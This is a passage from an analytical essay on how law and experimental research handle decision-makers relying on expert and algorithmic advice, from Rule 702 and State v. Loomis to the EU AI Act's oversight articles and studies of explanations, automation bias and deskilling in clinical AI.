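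The judges also used arithmetic to see that the families' statistical evidence would not prove their case even if it was sound. The families had to show that the drug had more likely than not caused the defects. Suppose that 10 babies in 10,000 have a certain defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 have it with the drug. Ten of those 15 would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any one case is a third. That chance rises above a half only if the drug more than doubles the risk, and none of the families' statistical experts said that it did.

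Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has expressly required the party calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury about how much weight the evidence deserved.

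In an American jury trial, the expert has the knowledge, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the testimony, and the jury decides what to believe. The judge has to understand the expert's method well enough to assess whether it is reliable and was applied properly. That requires more than knowing that the expert has a good reputation, but much less than being able to do the expert's work.

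### The French judge's freedom to disagree

In French civil procedure, the judge usually appoints the expert and sets the questions, and the expert may not give opinions on the law. Under Article 246 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the expert's findings and conclusions do not bind the judge. The judge can ask for clarification and must give reasons for the judgment. There is no equivalent of the Daubert test, so the judge need not check the expert's method against a set list of questions.

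Article 246 leaves judges free to reject an expert's conclusions, but it does not give them the knowledge they would need to disagree. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a case from the administrative courts, where judges have the same freedom. A young woman had died after hospital treatment, and her parents sued the hospital. The French court asked an expert practically the same question that it had to answer itself. Because the subject was outside the judges' knowledge, the European court thought his report was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on their view of the facts. The expert had interviewed hospital staff without giving the parents a chance to question them, and the European court ruled that the parents had not had a fair hearing.

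The European court required that the parents be able to challenge the expert while he was still forming his opinion, but it did not require the judges to learn more medicine. The parents had an obvious motive to look for mistakes and could have hired their own doctor to help.

### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis had less opportunity to challenge the advice in his case. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Officials' sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rated him a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated how it weighed the facts as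 a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that the secrecy of how COMPAS calculated his risk score denied him due process. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and his criminal record. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court ruled that a judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

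Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge in writing that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. It must also note that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its users need to keep checking and adjusting it.

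Here the judge decides, but only the company knows how the score is calculated. The judge has to understand the warnings, but they don't show how far a score may be wrong or in which direction, so she can't tell how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers.

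Requiring independent reasons is more useful, because it gives the defendant a justification he can dispute. But it doesn't reveal how the score affected the sentence. If a judge would have given four years without the score and gave six after seeing it, she can probably still list enough about the offence and the offender's record to support six. An appeal court won't learn from her reasons that the score added two years.

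### When a machine gives evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses and any AI system they rely on, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers a system's output without an expert. Furman's example is facial recognition evidence from someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The jury can't see the system cross-examined, and the system's mistakes may be hard to find. Furman's committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

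Public comments were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts already faced the problem, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem yet. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, because it could cover far more than AI. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

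The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the accompanying note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data represented the population in the case, whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined it. The other side should also have enough information about how and why the system works.

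Under the note, when nobody can explain how a system works, a court should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. Evidence of past accuracy could therefore replace an explanation of the output, though a person would still have to present that evidence and answer questions about it. The committee also proposes that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

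None of this is law. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to move the rule forward, and the law firm Proskauer reports that the parent committee sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the lawyers' advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

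The draft rule would not have helped Loomis, because it covers evidence that a party presents at a federal trial. The Wisconsin judge saw his score at a sentencing hearing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply.

### What directors may take on trust

Company directors can rely on advice with much less scrutiny. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside advisers, if the adviser was chosen with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the adviser's expertise.

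A director who relies on an engineer's report about a bridge has to know that the author is an engineer whose field is bridges, and that the company chose the engineer carefully. She doesn't have to follow the calculations. Hardwig thought a layperson could have grounds of this kind for trusting an expert.

The Delaware Supreme Court limited the statute's protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale for 55 dollars a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had suggested the price himself, had not read the merger agreement, and knew no more than they did about what the company was worth. The court held that the statute did not protect the directors, because a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

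*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) concerned the Walt Disney Company's contract with Michael Ovitz, who left after 14 months with a payment that shareholders put at more than 140 million dollars. The directors' defence was that they had relied on a pay expert. The court said the shareholders could defeat this defence by showing, for instance, that the directors did not really rely on the expert, that they had chosen him carelessly, or that the issue was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever he had said. So a director can rely on an expert's analysis without understanding it, but she can't ignore a problem that anyone would notice.

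German law requires more. The managers of Ision, an internet company, had issued shares in breach of company law and defended themselves by pointing to advice from a law firm. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that managers who lack the necessary expertise may rely on legal advice only if they consult an independent professional qualified for the question, give that person a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents, and then carefully check whether the answer is plausible.

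In 2015 the same court explained that managers carrying out this plausibility check must consider whether the adviser had and used all the necessary information, and whether the advice gives consistent answers to the questions that would occur to someone without legal training. They do not have to review the law themselves. Independence means that nobody has told the adviser what to conclude. A manager must therefore read the advice and follow its reasoning as an intelligent layperson would, which a Delaware director often does not have to do.

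### Whether an opaque system could pass the German check

The Ision ruling was about legal advice from professionals, so applying it to software takes some extrapolation. Suppose a board wants to buy a company, and an opaque model values it at 80 million euros. The board can find out what information the model had. If the model's data ended last month, and last week the company lost a customer who brought in 40 percent of its revenue, the board knows the valuation is out of date.

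Checking whether the model used the information is harder, but the managers can experiment by entering the loss and running the model again. If the valuation falls only to 79 million, something is probably wrong. If it falls to 50 million, the model has passed one modest test. The managers can do this without knowing anything about the connections inside the model, although each test covers only the fact that someone thought to change.

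The model fails when the managers have questions, such as why it values the company at twice what a similar one sold for last year. A bare figure of 80 million doesn't explain the difference. A language model would give reasons, but they might not be what produced the figure. The advice could also lack independence, because the managers could rerun the model with more optimistic assumptions until it gives the price they had already agreed, in effect dictating the adviser's conclusion.

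An opaque system could therefore contribute to advice that passes the check, but its output alone should not pass. The managers' safest course would be to hire a qualified valuer who has tested the model on past sales, compares its answer with other methods and takes responsibility for the result. They could then question the person they rely on. Delaware directors have a similar reason to involve a person, because the statute protects reliance on outside advice from "any other person", and a program is not obviously a person. But if the valuer simply copies the model's figure into a signed report, the managers have no better reason to trust it.

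### Doctors who can review the basis

American law treats a doctor's ability to check advice as a reason to regulate the adviser less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that helps health professionals to make decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

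1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals or give them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

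The fourth condition comes close to requiring that decision-makers have the adviser's reasons. Its practical requirements depend on what counts as the "basis". FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, recommends that the maker state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the software works in general, what data its developers used, and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

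Most of this information helps a doctor judge when to trust the software, but doesn't explain why it made a particular recommendation. She learns whether the developers tested it on patients like hers, but not how her patient's kidney function affected the result. FDA adds that it will help her to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by seeing which criteria in a practice guideline he met. A program that matches patients to guidelines can show this easily, but an opaque neural network could have trouble doing so even if it came with an excellent account of its training and testing. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the condition in other ways, so there is some doubt about how much of the reasoning behind a particular recommendation a doctor must be able to understand.

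A doctor also needs time to review the software's advice, so FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as smoking and blood pressure can be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours can't. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) also lists an alarm for sepsis as a device. FDA is partly worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it expects to increase when people are in a hurry.

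If software fails any of the conditions, doctors may still be able to use it, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. For many devices, the maker must satisfy the agency before selling them. The law thus accepts two kinds of protection. Either the doctor can review the basis of each recommendation, or a regulator can oversee the product on behalf of doctors who cannot. Image analysis always falls under the second kind, even if the program's reasoning is fully explained, because it fails the first condition.

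The exemption depends on the user's expertise, not her right to decide. A patient has the final say about her own treatment, but software that gives recommendations directly to patients remains a device, no matter how well its recommendations are explained. The condition also concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so the program does not become a device if a doctor never opens the explanation. A court might still find the doctor negligent if she follows bad advice that a competent doctor would have questioned.

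### When the score is the decision

In the European Union, a court may treat the adviser as the one who decided. After failing to get a loan, a woman in Germany asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighed the facts because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

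Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

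If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, the woman could have asked it for an explanation, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. The Court of Justice wanted to close this gap. As in *Mantovanelli*, the judges looked at the adviser's actual influence and not just at who had the formal power to decide.

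The ruling does not specify how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement between loan officers and the score is not enough to establish it, because an officer who reads every file may agree with the score as often as one who reads none. A lender that wants to show that its staff made the decisions could keep records of cases where they overrode the score and why.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian phone company that had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. The company must therefore explain the score to the customer, but the ruling doesn't require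 the employee who turns the customer away to understand it.

### Competence, training and authority

The EU's AI Act does specify what the person overseeing a system should understand. Its rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the companies that build them. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

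- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

An overseer who meets this standard knows what a score means, where it applies and what often goes wrong with it. The Colorado caseworker who did not know what a score of 12 meant would fall short. But Article 14 does not require that an overseer always be able to explain why a particular person received a particular score. Interpreting an output correctly may sometimes depend on knowing the reasons for it, but the article mentions only the interpretation tools that are available.

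Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. These people therefore need both the power to decide and the skill to use it. A well-trained clerk who needs her manager's permission for every override lacks the authority. A manager who can override anything still lacks the competence if they think that a score of 15 out of 20 means a 75 percent risk. The article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary, which presumably depends on the system.

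These two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The trade association Leaseurope reports a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices. In December 2026, therefore, a European lender must already take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but will not have to appoint an overseer under Article 26 for another year.

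### Reasoning or grounds for trust

| Who decides | Who knows | Grasp of the reasoning | Grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial judge, on what the jury may hear | Expert witness | Yes: the method and how the expert applied it | Yes: tests, error rates, acceptance |
| French civil judge | Expert, usually court-appointed | Enough to give reasons for the judgment | No fixed test |
| Wisconsin sentencing judge | Maker of the score | None, but needs independent reasons for the sentence | Only warnings |
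| Delaware director | Officer or outside expert | None, unless a problem is obvious | Yes: field of expertise, careful selection |
| German manager | Independent professional | Yes, as far as a layperson can follow it | Yes: qualifications, independence, full information |
| US doctor using exempt software | Software and its maker | Must be able to review the basis | Yes: data and clinical studies |
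| EU overseer, from December 2027 at the earliest | AI system and its maker | Must be able to interpret the output | Yes: capacities and limitations |

The trial judge and the German manager have to engage with the content of the advice, while the doctor only needs the means to do so. The Delaware director can rely almost entirely on reasons for trusting the adviser. EU overseers fall in between, because they mainly have to understand the system itself rather than its reasons for each output. None of them has to follow an algorithm's internal calculations.

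Some of the differences make sense. It is reasonable to expect a doctor to review a treatment recommendation, because she is trained to find faults in it. Shareholders choose directors to run a business, and few people would join a board if they had to check every engineer's calculations. Where the decision-maker can't judge the content, the law often requires someone else to judge it, such as the regulator who reviews a medical device or the expert who would have to vouch for an AI system under the draft Rule 707.

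The legal requirements do not become stricter as the stakes rise. A drug company sued for money can insist that the judge examine the methods of the other side's experts, but when Loomis faced years in prison, the judge could consult a risk score whose method nobody in the courtroom knew.

The law also requires very little knowledge of the value judgements in the advice that decision-makers receive. The Wisconsin warning about minority offenders comes closest to disclosing one, but a judge who reads it won't learn which measure of fairness the designers chose. A doctor could read everything the FDA recommends disclosing about a program's data and test results without learning that its designers had decided how many needless biopsies to accept to avoid one missed cancer.

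## What happens when people decide with algorithmic advice

The FDA recommends that makers of medical software describe its data and logic, on the assumption that doctors who know more about a program will use its advice better. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people the same advice with and without an explanation and counting how many decisions they get right. They also measure reliance, which is how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Some explanations help people use advice more efficiently, while others lead them to accept more wrong advice.

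### A score without reasons

Some of the best evidence that officials can decide well with unexplained advice comes from the Colorado child protection trial. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group whose scores the teams could see or a control group whose scores they could not. The approximately 170 workers who took part were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

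Children in the first group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), so this result is only suggestive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six kinds before the trial but had not said how they would combine them, which leaves some room for doubt, though all six fell.

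The teams investigated about as many families as in the control group and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score. But they chose different families, and investigators found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The teams' notes suggest a reason. When workers could see the score, they wrote more often about siblings, custody, and what was new in a family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

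Nobody explained individual scores to these workers. They had some understanding of what the output meant and where it applied, which was apparently enough. The trial can't show how much this knowledge contributed, because every worker had it.

The score alone might have done as well as the teams of workers who had it. The law did not allow a group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children the workers had visited, but whose scores were outside the top 30 percent, would have done no worse without a visit. Although this assumption favoured the score, the teams did slightly better whatever realistic benefit a visit was assumed to have, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

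Grimon and Mills also looked at children who scored 20 but whose reports the teams closed. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the teams couldn't see the score, and 0.1 above it when they could. So a rule requiring an investigation for every child who scored 20 would have caught many children whom the teams missed without the score, but few whom they missed with it.

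Grimon and Mills attribute part of the result to what the model left out. The model did not include the current allegation, partly for technical reasons, but they also describe its narrow range of information as an intentional choice by the agency. Workers therefore always knew they had something to add. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data is not necessarily better when a person makes the decision. This is plausible but untested, since no team in the trial used a version that included the allegation. Such a version might have predicted harm better, but workers might also have read the allegation less carefully.

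### When a pair does worse than one of its members

The idea that people need something to add fits an older body of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

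Whether people and AI did better together than the stronger of the two did alone depended mainly on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, working together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, working together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One research team found both patterns when it ran the same experiment on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent.

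Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the point that being able to overrule a system helps only if a person can tell when she is right. It may also explain the result in Colorado, where the workers had read an allegation that was not available to the model.

Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference to how well the pairs did. The result for explanations is an average over very different explanations and tasks, so some kinds of explanation may help while others do harm. In more than 95 percent of the set-ups, the AI gave advice and a person made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

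In Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, AI sorted the scans so that radiologists could read most of them once instead of twice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the trial of 105,934 women, this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it had no group in which AI worked alone.

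Doctors gained much less from a general-purpose chatbot. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Sánchez, the model, GPT-4, scored 92 percent by itself. The doctors could ask the chatbot to explain any answer, so a lack of explanations probably didn't hold them back.

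### Language models that explain themselves

The most encouraging recent result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists each to diagnose 20 real cases. One group worked unaided. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

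Part of that advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it did not. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. It also did not obviously help radiologists catch mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30 percent of the time, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

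*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a larger benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model alone answered 60 percent correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 percent right, and people who also saw its explanations got 72.5 percent. Here the explanations did help people notice errors. Those who saw them accepted 89.2 percent of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5 percent of its mistakes.

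In other experiments, explanations only made people agree with the model more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw a prediction without an explanation followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions by at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy did not improve.

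Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose participants who would struggle to check the answers themselves. They gave 125 people with a high school education eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants fell into five groups of 25, according to what they saw besides the answer. The table shows how many answers they accepted as correct. (The last column follows from the accuracy figures in the paper.)

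| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This understates the benefit of the full reasoning, which led participants to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. They also say that such explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group given no explanation. Each figure in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so gaps of five or six points may be due to chance.

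These studies might disagree because their participants differed in how well they could check what they read. Someone answering an LSAT question can compare each step of an explanation with the passage, while a school leaver may be unable to tell whether a step in a physics derivation is sound. That would fit the earlier point that reasons are most useful to a decider who can weigh them. But people also miss flaws they might have caught. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Participants who agreed with it more also noticed fewer errors.

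Showing people arguments on both sides is a promising way to help them when a model is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who discussed questions with a language model and found no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. But when the model's guess was wrong, people who had also seen arguments for each of the two possible answers did better than people who had not. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Listing alternatives may not be enough. When GPT-4 gave radiologists five possible diagnoses and both its first choice and its explanation were wrong, they accepted that first choice 80 percent of the time. The list gave a reason for each diagnosis, which is different from giving an argument against the first.

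### Heatmaps and bathrooms

Before language models could write out their reasons, researchers mostly tested explanations in the form of pictures and formulas. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw some cases with advice from an ordinary model and some with advice from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

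| Advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps for these patients highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have worked out that something was wrong, since low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. On average, though, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, and their true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

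So the experiment does not prove that explanations are useless against bias, and a heatmap is a poor explanation anyway. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there or why that should count as evidence of pneumonia. An explanation that read "this patient is over 80" would have been much easier to question. Heatmaps also did little in an experiment that did not use a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and then to 88.5 percent with highlighted images, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

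A readable formula avoids the problem of vague pictures. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople in total estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula behind them, with its weights, while the rest saw a black box. The formula used either two or eight facts about an apartment.

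People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-fact black box, although most participants would have done better by copying the model. The model also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

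Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the formula and the black box essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. An agency could adopt both remedies with little effort, by flagging a family whose circumstances are rare in the training data and by asking a supervisor to record her opinion before the score appears.

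### Whether relying on advice wears away skill

A supervisor can record a useful opinion of her own only if she still knows how to form one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to take away the routine work that keeps people in practice and leave them with the rare, difficult cases. Human oversight may have the same weakness, because a supervisor with a better system has to work things out herself less often and may be less prepared when it fails.

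Colonoscopy provides some of the first direct evidence on whether relying on software weakens doctors' own skills. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use such software routinely. In examinations without the software, their detection rate fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. If the patients were similar, about six more people in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma.

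The researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could have caused some or all of the drop. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

A later trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3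 percent after its removal. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

This is reassuring, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors had also typically used the software for only about a hundred examinations each, so the trial is weak evidence about a doctor who relies on it for ten years.

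The little evidence there is suggests that people who learn with such software from the start are not in more danger, even though they have no earlier skill to fall back on. In a retrospective study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with the software later performed better examinations than those who had not. A program that repeatedly marks polyps may teach beginners what to look for.

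All three studies measured how well doctors find polyps unaided. Overseeing the software also takes skill at noticing when it has missed something or marked a harmless fold, and doctors could lose one skill while keeping the other. Training people about AI does not make them immune to its mistakes. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to overrule the software could have them do some examinations without it and track their results. This would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse.

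### What an accuracy score leaves out

The experiments on explanations tested three of the five things a decider might understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people how a model works inside. The studies of heatmaps and language models gave people reasons for a particular output, or something that looked like reasons. The note about the unusual apartment concerned where the output applies, and it reduced mistakes more than the formula did. This is only one result, but it suggests researchers have paid too little attention to the limits of a system's advice compared with its inner workings.

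None of the participants in these experiments were told about the value choices in the advice. Researchers could tell half of a group of supervisors that a threshold treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless visit, and see whether their decisions then better matched their own views. They could not mark the decisions against a single answer key, because supervisors may reasonably weigh the errors differently.

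Measures of accuracy also leave out responsibility. A radiologist who accepts a correct diagnosis without reading the explanation scores as well as one who checked every step, but only the second could justify the decision to the patient. An explanation that does not improve accuracy may therefore still be worth having, because it helps people justify a decision or challenge it. April could use the reasons for her rejection to challenge it even if they had not helped Herbert decide.

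The results are a bigger problem for the argument that explanations make the decider responsible. Baum and colleagues want Herbert to have the system's reasons so that he can tell when he is discriminating. Jabbour's clinicians had roughly that kind of information. The heatmap highlighted the bones, but seeing it did not significantly improve their accuracy. If a patient had come to harm, the hospital could have said that the clinician had the explanation and should have noticed. It would be unfair to blame a clinician on those grounds when the explanations gave no clear help on average, and an organisation that supplies such explanations may be protecting itself more than the patient.

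### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar criticism of governments. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and the rules for particular risk scores. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in some serious decisions if there is "meaningful human review". Such policies rely on the person to catch the system's errors, but Green found that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably.

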